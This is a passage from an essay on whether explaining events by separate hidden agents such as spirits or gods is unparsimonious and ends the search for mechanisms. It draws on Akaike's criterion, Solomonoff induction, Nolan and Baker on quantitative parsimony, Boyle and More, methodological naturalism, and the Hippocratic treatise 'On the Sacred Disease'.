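| Law of friction | C − 4.5 | 1 | C − 5.5 | C − 5.5 |
| Ten demons | C | 10 | C − 10 | C − 10 |

Each adjustable parameter improves the fit to the old data by half a unit of log-likelihood and worsens the fit to the new data by the same amount, which is why Akaike's criterion subtracts one for each. The demon theory fits the first ten trips better than the law by 4.5 units, a factor of about 90 in probability, and fits the next ten worse by the same amount. Even this comparison favors the demon theory, because the physicist repeated the same loads. If the physicist tries an eleventh load, the law predicts the drag, but the believer can't predict it without first finding out how strong the eleventh demon is.

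Akaike's criterion counts adjustable parameters, not agents. If Faustus says that every newton of load brings out a thousand identical demons, the only number he can adjust is their common strength, and his theory gets the same score as the law of friction. The criterion therefore supports premise 3 only where the believer can adjust each agent's strength or aim separately. People normally use separate agents this way, but not always.

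Akaike's criterion is also useful only if the data contain random errors. In *Parsimony and Overfitting* (2026), the philosopher McIntyre distinguishes *non-ideal* parsimony, which protects against fitting noise, from *ideal* parsimony, which would favour simple theories even without noise. McIntyre argues that scientific practice strongly supports non-ideal parsimony but only weakly supports ideal parsimony. Philosophers often test theories against intuitions, whose errors tend to come from systematic bias, which parsimony does not correct. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (2009), Huemer reviewed four accounts of why parsimony is a virtue in science and similarly found that none extends naturally to two well-known philosophical uses of parsimony, one of which is the argument that only physical things exist.

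A dispute about what causes fevers in a valley is scientific in this sense, because the villagers have records that contain accidents and mistakes. The dispute about whether God wills each fact of biology is closer to the philosophical cases. Redeemed biology has no more adjustable parameters than ordinary biology, so it gets the same Akaike score, and anyone who rejects it needs other grounds for doing so.

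Very complex models sometimes predict well, including some with more adjustable parameters than data points. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reconsiders parsimony in light of such successes. They show that a bare count of parameters can be a poor guide, but they do not justify positing the ten demons. In a successful complex model, each parameter typically affects many predictions, so what scientists learn from one case changes what they expect in others, whereas each demon's strength affects only one trip.

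### Thor and Maxwell's equations

The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein is supposed to have said that the simplest explanation of anything is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." This is a good joke against Occam's razor because the sentence is short and mentions only one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, which concerns what a theory posits, from elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of its basic principles, and the witch explanation seems to do well on both.

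Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, answers Heinlein in *Occam's Razor* (2007). He argues that the sentence is short only because speaker and listener already know what "witch" means. We could shorten it further by agreeing to say "Fnord!" instead, but this would not make the theory simpler. To measure complexity fairly, we have to include everything the words stand for.

Yudkowsky measures complexity using *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical theory of prediction that treats each hypothesis as a computer program assigning probabilities to possible data. A program of L bits gets a prior of 1/2ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the prior and has to at least double the likelihood to be worth including. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. A program that stores this exact sequence makes it 64 times more probable than a fair coin does, but the six stored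 bits reduce the prior by a factor of 64, so storing the sequence gains nothing.

In the multiplication example, a prior of 1/10 corresponds to about 3.3 bits and a prior of 1/1,000 to about 10, so three independent spirits at 1/10 each require about as many bits as the single cause.

The witch hypothesis does badly by this measure. Saying that a witch was responsible does not help someone tell a friend that a sequence came out as 0101010101. Yudkowsky calls the accusation a "useless prologue" because the friend still needs to hear the sequence.

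A reader objected that the pattern 01010101 could be evidence for a witch, since a being with human tastes might well prefer it to a random jumble. Yudkowsky replied that we could send the rule for the pattern and leave out the witch. The reader then accepted that a pattern may favour a witch over pure chance, but not over the simpler hypothesis that something else produced it.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about lightning. Norse people explained it by an angry, powerful agent, Thor, while physicists explain it using Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. Thor is the more complex explanation, because anger depends on an enormously complicated brain. A programmer could simulate Maxwell's equations with a fairly short program, but simulating an emotional mind would take a far longer one. Thor seems much simpler to us because we understand anger without being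 taught, whereas understanding the equations takes years of study.

Commenters soon pointed out that the Norse knew about human beings, so their model of the world already had to include angry agents. One added that ordinary language reflects what people have learned about their surroundings, and that the Norse would have done badly if they had judged every explanation by the length of a computer program. On this view, the thunder god is a bad theory because it fails when people investigate thunder, not because it is complicated.

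The objection attracted little notice until 2019, when somebody repeated the Thor argument in a forum discussion called *Occam's Razor: In need of sharpening?* A user named cousin_it replied that once a description of the world includes one humanlike brain, describing another should take few extra bits, just as programmers write a routine once and reuse it. If someone finds a vase knocked over, it is reasonable to ask whether the wind or a person did it, and nobody considers a person less likely because brains are complicated. According to cousin_it, Thor adds complexity because of his supernatural powers, which nobody has ever observed.

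One participant answered that we can observe brains without having to treat them as basic parts of the world. Another agreed that brains are not basic, but said this does not matter when we ask what caused something. Members of a prehistoric tribe who see a distant fire can reasonably doubt that a human lit it because few humans live nearby, or because they have never seen anyone light a fire. They would be wrong to doubt it merely because human brains are more complicated than other things that start fires.

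A third participant objected that brains result from physical laws acting under certain conditions, whereas the Thor hypothesis puts a mind directly into the theory. cousin_it replied that the Thor of Norse mythology has a father and a mother, and so results from earlier conditions as much as a neighbour named Bob does. The other participant said that nobody uses Bob to explain a fundamental force. The two turned out to be discussing different claims. cousin_it agreed that the laws of nature are unlikely to include a humanlike mind, and had only denied that the complexity of such minds is a reason to reject Thor as the cause of lightning.

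Yudkowsky's argument therefore works against a mind that takes the place of Maxwell's equations, while cousin_it is right about a creature who lives in the world and throws lightning, which is what the Norse believed in. But the complexity of minds still matters when we ask how the creature's powers work. When a human gets angry and breaks a vase, nerves and muscles connect the anger to the vase, and the ordinary laws of physics cover every step. If Thor's anger causes lightning directly, there must be a further law connecting the two. That law would have to specify anger, which is very complicated to describe in physical terms. The added complexity therefore comes from Thor's powers, as cousin_it claimed, but partly because minds are complex, as Yudkowsky argued.

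If Thor made lightning with a machine that obeyed known laws, the explanation would need no new law. People would reject it mainly because nobody has found Thor or the machine.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original essay, cousin_it suggested that if intelligence has a short mathematical recipe, a program for an intelligent god might be quite short too. Another reader replied that the program has to specify a mind that wants the world to behave as if Maxwell's equations were true, not just any mind. The easiest way to do that is probably to include the equations among the god's wishes, which makes the program longer than the equations alone. Roland's redeemed version of biology is longer than ordinary biology in the same way, which gives a reason to prefer ordinary biology. That reason depends on the assumption that shorter programs deserve higher priors.

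Measuring complexity by the length of the shortest program has its own difficulties. No computer can calculate that length in general, and it depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters all lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little when there is a lot of data. But in a language with a one-symbol command for "angry thunder god", an explanation involving Thor would be very short, and with only a few lightning strikes to explain, the choice of language could determine which explanation is shorter. The measure is much more convincing against a useless addition, such as a witch who causes a pattern, because in any ordinary language it takes longer to state the pattern and the witch than to state the pattern alone.

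### Fewer kinds or fewer individuals

Positing Thor's mind adds little complexity or improbability because people already accept that minds like his exist. A believer could say the same about spirits. Once we accept that one spirit exists, perhaps positing a second adds little or no further complexity or improbability.

The American philosopher David Lewis argued in *Counterfactuals* (1973) that other possible worlds are as real as our own, so there are vastly more worlds than people think. He defended this by distinguishing *qualitative parsimony*, which favours fewer kinds of thing, from *quantitative parsimony*, which favours fewer things of each kind. He accepted the first, but wrote that he recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". Since everybody already believes in one world, Lewis was asking people to accept only more things of that kind.

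In *Quantitative Parsimony*, Nolan (1997) argues against Lewis with an example from physics. When some radioactive atoms decay, the nucleus gives off an electron, but physicists in the 1920s and 1930s found that the electron carried away less energy than the nucleus had lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli instead proposed that an unseen particle carried off the rest, and Enrico Fermi developed the idea and popularized the name "neutrino". The particle also accounted for some missing *spin*, a quantity that each type of particle carries in a fixed amount.

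Two smaller particles, or seventeen million, could have carried off the missing energy and spin just as well. Each theory posits one new kind of particle, so they are equally good by Lewis's standard. Yet Pauli and Fermi normally assumed a single neutrino. Nolan argues that if the number of particles made no difference, they should have suspended judgement about how many there were, and he thinks they were obviously right not to.

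A rule against entities that explain nothing does not exclude the extra neutrinos. Nolan points out that the theory with seventeen million neutrinos needs every one of them, because removing any one would leave a little of the energy unaccounted for. The rule does not exclude separate spirits either, since each is posited to explain a different effect.

Nolan's other example comes from chemistry. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam. Amedeo Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, so each oxygen molecule had to supply two molecules of steam. He proposed that an oxygen molecule consists of two atoms. Four atoms, or eight thousand, would also have fitted the results if the other molecules had correspondingly more atoms. André-Marie Ampère did propose four, for geometrical reasons that later chemists rejected. Nolan objects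 only to choosing a larger number without a reason.

These examples make quantitative parsimony plausible, but Nolan admits he cannot explain why it is a virtue. Baker offers an explanation for some cases in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power* (2003). The missing spin in each decay was 1/2, which might be one neutrino with a spin of 1/2 or ten with a spin of 1/20 each. If particles with a spin of 1/20 exist, we should expect some experiment to produce one alone, or nine together with a total of 9/20, but physicists had never found such amounts missing. Someone who believes in a single neutrino can say that no particles have so little spin, while someone who believes in ten has to add a further law, for example that neutrinos always come in tens, and then explain why that law holds.

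Baker argues that positing fewer neutrinos is better because it helps to explain what physicists have *not* observed. This explanation depends on each neutrino having a fixed spin. The missing energy gave no reason to prefer one neutrino to ten, because it varied continuously from one decay to another. Baker limits his account to cases he calls *additive*, in which the contributions of identical things add up to produce an effect. Unseen planets are not identical and their pulls can cancel out, so he thinks the preference for one planet over several needs a different defence.

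The number of agents can matter in a similar way for spirits. Suppose a believer says that ten identical spirits have to push together to blow down a barn. People should then sometimes find the damage that three or four spirits would do. If barns always either stand untouched or fall flat, the believer has to explain why the spirits never work in smaller groups. But separate-agent explanations usually posit a different spirit for each effect, and Baker's account does not cover that.

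Lewis, Nolan and Baker would disagree about whether adding one more spirit of an already accepted kind makes a theory less parsimonious. Lewis would say it does not, but that doesn't mean we should believe in the additional spirit. The claim that there are two spirits cannot be more probable than the claim that there is at least one, by the rule about conjunctions, and a believer still needs evidence that the second spirit caused anything.

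Nolan would count the new spirit against a theory. He holds that we should count the members of each kind separately, because otherwise anyone who believes in infinitely many numbers could add neutrinos without increasing the total. He also suggests that small additions matter less when the total is already large. Going from one thing to thirty-one is a significant change, whereas adding thirty to several billion is not. A second spirit would therefore count heavily against a theory, but the objection would weaken as more were added and be very slight by the billionth.

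Baker's answer depends on which kinds of things people already accept. He imagines that physicists had already posited particles with spins of 1/2 and 1/20 before they studied the decay. He thinks we would then have little or no reason to prefer one spin-1/2 particle to ten spin-1/20 particles, since both kinds exist on either theory. He finds it unclear whether there is any rational reason to prefer fewer things of an accepted kind. On Baker's view, if people had good evidence for fever spirits, they would have little reason to prefer explaining the next fever by one spirit instead of two.

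Jansson and Tallant think that Nolan counts in the wrong way. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many decays, the total number of neutrinos is infinite whether each decay produces one or two, yet the one-neutrino theory still seems better. They propose counting only the things a theory uses to explain a particular fact. This works well for neutrinos, but it surprisingly allows a separate spirit for each disaster. Someone who explains the fever by one spirit and the failed harvest by another has used the smallest possible number each time. The second spirit counts as extravagant only if we treat the fever and the failed harvest as a single thing to explain, as the multiplication example does. The villagers have good reason to do this if the two disasters tend to occur together.

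The believer might also argue that later spirits add no complexity if earlier ones produced them. Baron and Tallant (2018), in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*, discuss a thesis called Free Derivatives, according to which the number of *derivative* things, those that depend on something more basic, makes no difference to parsimony. If spirits have children, later generations might therefore seem to leave the story just as parsimonious. But the thesis concerns only parsimony. Each further claim about the family can still lower the probability of the whole story, because the earlier spirits might have had no children, or none that took an interest in harvests.

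How much a new spirit counts against a theory depends heavily on what the believer means by "the same kind". If the kind is simply "spirit", the harvest spirit belongs to it, but its power over crops is a new assumption that needs its own support. If the kind is "spirit that causes fevers", people may know its habits well, and the next fever may need no new assumptions. But the harvest spirit is then a new kind of thing, and even Lewis would count that against the theory.

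## Whether naming an agent ends the search for a mechanism

According to premise 4, people who have named an agent no longer have a reason to look for a mechanism. The two parodies did little to support this claim, but scientists and philosophers have argued about it since the seventeenth century.

### A watch and its maker

Robert Boyle, one of the founders of experimental science in England, made a closely related point in *The Grounds for and Excellence of the Corpuscular or Mechanical Philosophy* (1674). He argued that bodies behave as they do because of the size, shape, arrangement and motion of their parts. Some of his rivals preferred vague agents, such as a soul of the world. Boyle granted that these answers may tell us something, but he thought a curious person would still want to know how the agent produces its effect. For example, the name of the watchmaker tells us very little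 about how a watch strikes the hours.

The watchmaker exists and did make the watch, so Boyle's complaint doesn't depend on doubts about the agent. He says much the same about witchcraft, using the example of a physician who is told that a witch or the devil produced a patient's strange symptoms. A competent physician, Boyle says, will try to trace the symptoms to a better-known illness, such as epilepsy. If that fails, he will admit how little he knows and keep studying the patient's body until he has at least a probable explanation.

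This example supports only part of premise 4. It shows that "a witch did it" is no substitute for a mechanism, but Boyle's physician keeps searching after he hears that answer. He could keep searching even if he believed it, since a witch might work by giving people epilepsy. Boyle thought that even an angel could hardly change a body without moving some of its parts. Naming an agent therefore leaves the question of mechanism open, and only people who mistake the name for a mechanism stop searching.

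Boyle also noticed that believers in hidden agents readily accept a clear mechanism when offered one. Philosophers who thought that intelligences moved the planets still explained a lunar eclipse by the Earth's shadow, without asking what the intelligences had to do with it.

### The Spirit of Nature

Boyle's opponent Henry More, a Cambridge theologian, used Boyle's own experiments as evidence for an immaterial cause. In 1660 Boyle had published his results with an air pump, a cylinder with a piston that entered from below. When he drew the piston down without letting air in above it, it rose again by itself, even with more than a hundred pounds hanging from it. Boyle attributed this to the outside air pressing on the underside of the piston while almost nothing pressed on the top.

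More attributed some phenomena to a "Spirit of Nature". Joseph (2024), in *The Spirit of Nature and the spirit of God*, quotes his definition of it as an immaterial substance that pervades all matter and produces whatever "cannot be resolved into mere Mechanical powers". More also used it to explain gravity and magnetism.

Air pressure explains how much the piston can lift as well as why it rises. At sea level, air presses with about 14.7 pounds on each square inch. A piston three inches across has an area of about 7.1 square inches, so it should lift about 104 pounds, and one twice as wide should lift four times as much. The pressure should also be lower on a mountain, where there is less air overhead. Florin Périer had confirmed this in 1648 by carrying a tube of mercury up the Puy de Dôme in France. The mercury stood about three inches lower at the top than at the bottom. Nobody could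 have predicted any of these figures from the Spirit of Nature.

Boyle replied to More at length in *Tracts written by the Honourable Robert Boyle* (1672). According to Kucharski (2017), in *Robert Boyle vs. Henry More on Acquiring Knowledge*, Boyle dismissed the Spirit as "a meer Hypothesis" and contrasted it with the weight of water, which experiments had directly proved. He admitted that he did not know what causes gravity. Both men stopped at something they could not explain, but Boyle left the cause of gravity open, while More thought he had found it.

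It is less clear that the Spirit stopped More from taking an interest in mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry More* describes him as one of the first people in Britain to teach René Descartes's mechanical philosophy. He also found technical faults in it, pointing out, for example, that the whirlpools of matter Descartes used to explain the heavens should produce cylinders instead of spheres. He wanted every university in Europe to teach Descartes so that students would learn how far mechanical causes reach "and where they fall short". More thought only an immaterial substance could account for what mechanical causes left unexplained, and that this would help to prove the existence of God.

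More's belief gave him a reason both to study mechanisms and to hope that they would fail. In 1659 he invoked the Spirit only where mechanical causes seemed inadequate. By 1668 he was writing that there was "no purely Mechanicall Phaenomenon in the whole Universe", and after that no successful mechanism could count against the Spirit. Descartes had warned of something like this in a reply to More that he drafted in 1649 but never sent, writing that nothing keeps us from the truth more than inventing something and then accepting it because the invention pleases us.

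More's career is good evidence that a vague cause can turn someone against mechanisms. But the Spirit of Nature is not a hidden agent in the sense of premise 4, because More defines it as "without Sense and Animadversion". It neither perceives nor thinks, so it has powers but no aims of its own.

### Empty names without agents

If a cause with no aims can do this harm, the problem may be that the answer explains nothing. Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, thought so. He mocked earlier philosophers for inventing faculties "like little demons or spirits" that did whatever was required, and said they might as well have claimed that watches tell the time by a faculty of "clockness". Falkenstein's *Early Modern Philosophy* quotes the passage at the head of a chapter on Boyle.

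The best-known joke of this kind comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a would-be doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. The answer mostly repeats the question, but it does imply that something in the opium is responsible, rather than the warm bed or the patient's expectations, and a chemist can look for that ingredient. In the early 1800s the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner separated opium into its ingredients and tested them on animals until he found the one that caused sleep. He first called it the *principium somniferum*, or sleep-making principle, and it is now called morphine. His first name for it explained little more than Molière's phrase, but it did no harm because he used it as a label for something he still had to find and study.

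Vitalism, the theory that a special force distinguishes living things from dead matter, is a more serious example. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007), Yudkowsky quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky says that people who explain a hand's movement by a vital force feel that they know why it moves, but they can't say whether a moving hand will give off heat or absorb it unless they have already observed which happens.

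Yudkowsky lists four signs of what he calls a mysterious answer:

1. It satisfies people's curiosity without telling them what to expect.
2. It has no moving parts, only a single substance or force whose workings nobody describes.
3. The people who offer it are proud that the phenomenon defeats ordinary science.
4. The phenomenon is as mysterious after the answer as it was before.

The Spirit of Nature shows the first three signs fairly clearly. But the second sign alone can't condemn an explanation, because Newton's law of gravity also described a force without any moving parts. Newton could not say how the Sun pulls on the Earth, yet astronomers could use his law to calculate where a planet would be next year. The first sign is the important one for premise 4, and it combines a fact about the hypothesis with a fact about the people who accept it.

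Readers of the essay objected that vitalism was not as empty as Yudkowsky claimed. He had written that the theory suffered a major blow when Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, from ordinary chemicals, which could not have happened to a theory compatible with everything. One reply granted the point and added that such theories all exclude the discovery of an explanation that isn't mysterious.

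Vitalism did not always end research either. Louis Pasteur believed that only living cells could carry out fermentation. Eduard Buchner disproved this in 1897 by fermenting sugar with cell-free juice pressed from yeast. But Pasteur's belief had led him to use a microscope to find out which organisms produce which kind of fermentation, and much of what he found was right. Biologists could tell from his version of the theory where to look and what should never happen, while Kelvin's remarks gave them much less to work with.

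### Believers who looked for mechanisms

A thing can be the work of an agent and also come about through a series of physical steps, as a watch does. Naming an agent therefore does not logically rule out a mechanism. If it stops people from looking for one, as premise 4 claims, it does so through habit, and some of the people who did most to find mechanisms did not have that habit.

Robert Boyle thought that God had set matter moving, established the laws of motion and continued to uphold them, and that everything else in nature followed from bodies acting on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Boyle* describes his theology and his science as "a seamless whole". Henry More believed in the same God, but he and Boyle differed over what God was like. Kucharski explains that for More, God's goodness required a certain kind of world, and people could work out its main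 features by reasoning. Boyle thought God had chosen the laws freely and could have chosen others, so people had to find them by experiment.

Johannes Kepler's belief in a creator likewise encouraged him to look for mathematical laws in the heavens. Assuming a purpose in nature also led William Harvey to a mechanism, the circulation of the blood. He told Boyle that he had started from the valves in the veins. He could not believe that nature had put so many there without a purpose, and the most likely purpose seemed to be to let blood flow in only one direction.

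Isaac Newton's belief in God did not stop him from finding the law of gravity, but he also thought that the planets would gradually disturb one another's orbits and that God occasionally had to correct them. Leibniz ridiculed this in a 1715 letter, quoted in Murray's *Natural Providence (or Design Trouble)* (2003). He wrote that Newton's God had made such an imperfect watch that he had to wind, clean and even mend it, and that the more often a watchmaker has to mend his work, the less skilful he is. Leibniz thought that God had arranged nature well enough at the start for it to run by its own laws, and that God worked miracles only for religious purposes.

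Astronomers later found that the planets needed less help from God than Newton supposed. Observations had suggested that Jupiter was gradually speeding up and Saturn slowing down. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that this followed from Newton's law of gravitation. Five of Jupiter's years last almost exactly as long as two of Saturn's, so the effects of the planets' pull on each other build up for centuries and then reverse, in a cycle of about 900 years. Newton's appeal to God had not prevented others, including the devout Protestant Leonhard Euler, from working on the problem.

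These cases show that people who believe in an agent can still search for a mechanism, but they don't show how often the belief ends the search. Historians of science mostly write about people who found something. Anyone who attributed a phenomenon to a spirit and stopped investigating left no discovery to record, so a list of famous believers will make stopping look rarer than it is.

### God of the gaps

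Newton's mended watch and More's early use of the Spirit are examples of what people now call the *god of the gaps*, a god whom believers use to explain whatever science has not yet explained. This argument does make agents and mechanisms rival explanations, because each newly discovered mechanism removes some of the evidence for the god.

Some advocates of intelligent design accept this opposition. The biochemist Michael Behe wrote that if natural laws can explain a biological structure, we cannot conclude that anyone designed it. Murray, who is sympathetic to arguments for design, thinks this is a mistake and explains why with a game of poker. The host opens a new pack for every hand and wins five times in a row with four aces. The probability of getting four aces in one hand is about 1 in 54,000, so the other players search his sleeves. They find nothing, because he arranged the packs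 beforehand and broke no rule during play. The players were right to infer cheating before they knew how he did it, and they would still be right after learning that every card was dealt normally from the top of the pack.

God could have arranged the beginning of the universe so that natural laws would produce living things. Someone who looks only at the result cannot tell whether God did this or intervened later. Murray therefore recommends an induction that a believer can accept, which is that God usually works through laws and so probably did here too. A biologist who accepts this induction has as much reason to look for a mechanism as an atheist does.

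The price is that such a god no longer helps anyone to predict what the mechanism will be. Leibniz thought that assumptions about God's aims could sometimes help, and his favourite example was the bending of light when it passes from air into water. Snell's law describes this as follows:

sin(angle in air) / sin(angle in water) = speed in air / speed in water

Both angles are measured from a line at right angles to the surface. Leibniz believed that Willebrord Snell had found the law by supposing that light takes the easiest path. Snell left no clear account of his reasoning, but Pierre de Fermat derived the law in 1662 by assuming that light takes the quickest path. Light travels about 1.33 times as fast in air as in water, so a ray that passes from air into water at 45 degrees should continue at about 32 degrees, and it does. The assumption works because it singles out one of the possible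 paths. Physicists still use it without supposing that any agent intends light to take the quickest path.

Murray doubts that a designer's aims will often be so useful. A believer has to know both what the designer wanted and that the feature under study is related to it. Many plastic forks have a sharp burr at the end of the handle, which the manufacturer left because removing it was not worth the trouble. Someone who assumed that every part of a fork had a purpose would waste time looking for the burr's purpose.

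### Two defences of methodological naturalism

Modern scientists and historians leave gods and spirits out of their explanations, a practice known as *methodological naturalism*. If a historian said that the Union won the American Civil War because God wanted to punish the Confederacy for slavery, even colleagues who believe in God would be baffled. But if belief in an agent doesn't have to end the search for a mechanism, what justifies the practice?

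The philosopher Michael Ruse wrote that science by definition deals only with the natural. In 2005 a United States judge, John Jones, ruled against a school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, that had tried to introduce intelligent design into biology lessons. One of his grounds was that intelligent design broke science's "centuries-old ground rules" by allowing supernatural causes.

*In Defense of Naturalism* (Dawes, 2011) argues that this defence makes scientists look dogmatic. If the action of a god really were the best available explanation of some facts, scientists would have to admit this and then choose a worse explanation because of a definition. Ruse came close to accepting that result when he wrote that even a totally successful creationism would not give a scientific account of origins. He also admitted that the definition suited the courtroom, because the United States Constitution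 prevents state schools from teaching religion but not from teaching weak science.

The other defence treats the practice as a provisional rule that scientists have adopted because of its track record. In *How Not to Attack Intelligent Design Creationism* (2010), Maarten Boudry, Stefaan Blancke and Johan Braeckman call this defence "provisory" and the defence by definition "intrinsic". They favour the provisory defence, which holds that scientists could in principle find evidence for a supernatural cause but have had no success with such causes so far.

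Dawes reaches a similar position by separating a standard of evidence from a list of what probably exists, which people often combine. Scientists and historians insist that anyone who proposes an explanation must support it with evidence that any capable observer can check. This standard is permanent, but it does not exclude gods. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas met it when he argued for God's existence from the observable fact that things change. Scientists base their rough list of what probably exists on common sense and on which explanations have worked. They can revise this list, as physicists did when they accepted the neutrino, which they at first thought had neither size nor mass.

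Dawes argues that gods are missing from the list because in more than 400 years nobody has shown that an explanation by divine action meets the requirement and is better than its rivals. Natural explanations have often replaced divine ones, most famously when Charles Darwin explained the variety of living things in 1859. Geologists likewise ignore the suggestion that Martians put fossils on mountain tops to surprise us, and nobody accuses them of bias against extraterrestrial explanations.

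A believer can object that this is unfair, because if scientists ignore every explanation that mentions a god, no such explanation will ever succeed, and they will then cite that lack of success as a reason to keep ignoring them. Dawes replies that scientists resist all radical ideas at first but still accept some of them, and that intelligent design did get a hearing from scientists and academic publishers. A further answer is that much of the record of divine explanations comes from a time when scientists did not ignore them. Boyle and Newton were willing to credit God with effects in nature, as were most naturalists before Darwin.

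The record gives good reason to expect a natural explanation for the next unexplained fever, because many fevers once blamed on spirits turned out to be caused by bacteria or viruses. It is much weaker evidence about why there are any laws of nature, because nobody has ever explained that by finding a mechanism. For ordinary puzzles, the record also supports a practical version of premise 4. The search for a mechanism has succeeded so often that anyone who stops at the name of an agent is probably giving up something valuable.

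### Whether success explains God away

Some atheists go further and conclude from the same record that science has made God less probable by explaining what people once needed God to explain. In *Science, God and Ockham's razor*, Glass (2016) uses probability to work out when this reasoning is sound.

His example of a case where it works is a car that won't start. Suppose 5% of cars have a flat battery and, independently, 2% have a faulty starter motor. Either fault keeps a car from starting, and 1% of cars with neither fault fail to start for some other reason. When a car doesn't start, the probability that its starter motor is faulty rises from 2% to about 26%. If the owner then finds that the battery is flat, the probability falls back to 2%, because the flat battery *explains away* the evidence for a faulty starter motor.

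In Glass's other example, a friend fails to arrive at the station. Perhaps the friend missed the train, or work finished late. Learning that work finished late makes it more likely that the friend missed the train, because finishing late would lead to missing it.

Whether science explains God away depends on which example the case resembles. The invented figures below concern the orderly motion of the planets. In both columns, this motion has a probability of 0.9 if suitable natural laws exist, and 0.1 if neither laws nor a god exist.

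| | A god who would act directly | A god who acts only through laws |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the laws if the god exists | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the laws if no god exists | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of orderly motion with a god but no laws | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Belief in the god at the start | 50% | 50% |
| After seeing the orderly motion | 64% | 64% |
| After also discovering the laws | 50% | 67% |

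Orderly motion makes a god who would act directly more probable, but discovering the laws cancels the whole gain, as in the example of the faulty starter motor. A god who acts only through laws is like the missed train example, because the laws are themselves more likely if this god exists.

Glass thinks believers do best to defend a god of the second column, as Aquinas did when he said that God works through natural causes. He concludes that atheists cannot rely on the success of science alone, because they must first show that laws of nature are no more probable with a god than without one. This seems correct, but believers have a similar problem, because the result depends on the figures of 0.8 and 0.4, and nobody knows how to estimate them without assuming something about what a god would want.

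Glass's defence doesn't help people who posit separate agents either, because they usually suppose that a spirit sends the fever or throws the lightning itself, which puts the spirit in the first column. Glass also leaves out explanations that compete directly with accepted science, such as the claim that God created the fossils in place, because an accepted scientific explanation plainly displaces them.

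### Where explanations stop

In *If Naturalism Is True, Then Scientific Explanation Is Impossible*, the philosopher Tomas Bogardus turns the complaint about unexplained answers against naturalism, here meaning the belief that there are no gods or spirits.

1. A scientific explanation succeeds only if it relies on some regularity in nature.
2. No explanation succeeds if it relies on something that calls for an explanation but has none.
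3. If naturalism is true, every regularity in nature calls for an explanation but has none.

*Conclusion:* if naturalism is true, no scientific explanation succeeds.

Scientists explain many regularities by deeper ones, so the third step may look false. Bogardus thinks the deeper ones need explaining too, and that the series never reaches a satisfactory end without something beyond nature. He believes that scientific explanations do succeed, so he takes the argument as a reason to reject naturalism. Scientists could agree with him and still leave gods out of their research.

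One can reply that the second step sets too high a standard for explanation. Boyle explained the rising piston by the pressure of the air without knowing why air has weight. With his explanation, people could work out how much the piston would lift and why it would lift less on a mountain. Bogardus can answer that Boyle was ignorant of an explanation that did exist, whereas on naturalism there is ultimately none to find. But we can tell that Boyle's explanation was good without knowing which is the case. If its success depended on how the whole series of explanations ends, we could not yet tell whether any explanation has ever succeeded.

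The believer's explanations have to stop somewhere too. If God chose the law of gravity, we can ask why God chose that law and not another. Bogardus might say that God exists necessarily, or that a free choice needs no further cause. A naturalist could say, with about as much support, that the most basic laws are necessary or need no further cause. The two sides may never settle which is the better place to stop.

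Premise 4 depends more on how much people find out before they stop. Boyle stopped at the weight of the air. Others were able to continue from there to gravity, and eventually to Einstein's account of it, because each step left a definite question about the next. A person who says that a spirit wanted the piston to rise could also ask how the spirit moves it, but would have no idea where to start looking.

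## Whether believers in gods and spirits reason this way

Faustus and the villagers with their fever spirit are fictional. If real believers organise their gods and spirits differently, the argument against positing separate agents could be sound but apply to hardly anyone.

### The sacred disease

*On the Sacred Disease*, a Hippocratic text from about 400 BC, describes how healers of its day explained a disease that was roughly what we now call epilepsy. In the translation that Harland gives in *Persians*, the healers blame a particular god for each form of the fit.

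| What the patient does | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| Imitates a goat, roars, or has convulsions on the right side | The Mother of the Gods |
| Gives a loud, piercing cry like a horse | Poseidon |
| Passes excrement | Enodia, a goddess of roads |
| Passes thinner excrement more often, like a bird | Apollo Nomios, the Apollo of herdsmen |
| Foams at the mouth and kicks | Ares |
| Has terrors at night, leaps out of bed and runs outside | Hekate, or the spirits of dead heroes |

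This looks very much like separate-agent explanation, but the list isn't completely arbitrary. Poseidon was the god of horses and Ares the god of war, so the healers seem to have matched some of the symptoms to what Greeks already believed about the gods. They also didn't invent new gods, as Faustus would have done. But nobody could use the list to predict who would fall ill or when the next fit would come. It doesn't seem to have guided treatment either, since the author describes the same purifications and chants whichever god was blamed. He was competing with these healers for patients, so he may not have reported their views fairly.

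*On the Sacred Disease* first argues against the healers that people call the disease sacred only because it amazes them. Fevers that return every third or fourth day are just as amazing, it says, and so are people who shriek and rush outdoors in their sleep and then wake up sane. If amazement were enough, there would be many sacred diseases. A believer could accept that conclusion, but the healers had singled out one disease, and the treatise is right that their amazement gave them no reason to.

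His next argument is about diet. The healers told patients to avoid baths, eels, goat meat, onions and mint, and not to lie on goatskins. He replies that the Libyans of the interior eat goats, wear goatskin and sleep on it, so by this reasoning none of them should be healthy. And if avoiding certain foods does cure the disease, then the food is responsible, not a god. He argues similarly that anyone who can remove the disease by rituals could also cause it that way, which would make its cause human.

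Neither conclusion strictly follows. A god might make people ill through their food, just as Boyle's angel would have to move a body by moving its parts. And paying a ransom to free a hostage doesn't teach a family how to take hostages. But the diet argument does show that someone who knew which foods to avoid could treat the patient without knowing which god was involved.

The author makes a better argument from who gets the disease. Greek doctors sorted people by their predominant bodily fluid, such as phlegm or bile. He says, in the translation on Perseus, an online library of ancient texts, that a disease sent by the gods should strike everybody alike, but this one strikes phlegmatic people and spares bilious ones. A believer could answer that the gods may dislike phlegmatic people. A
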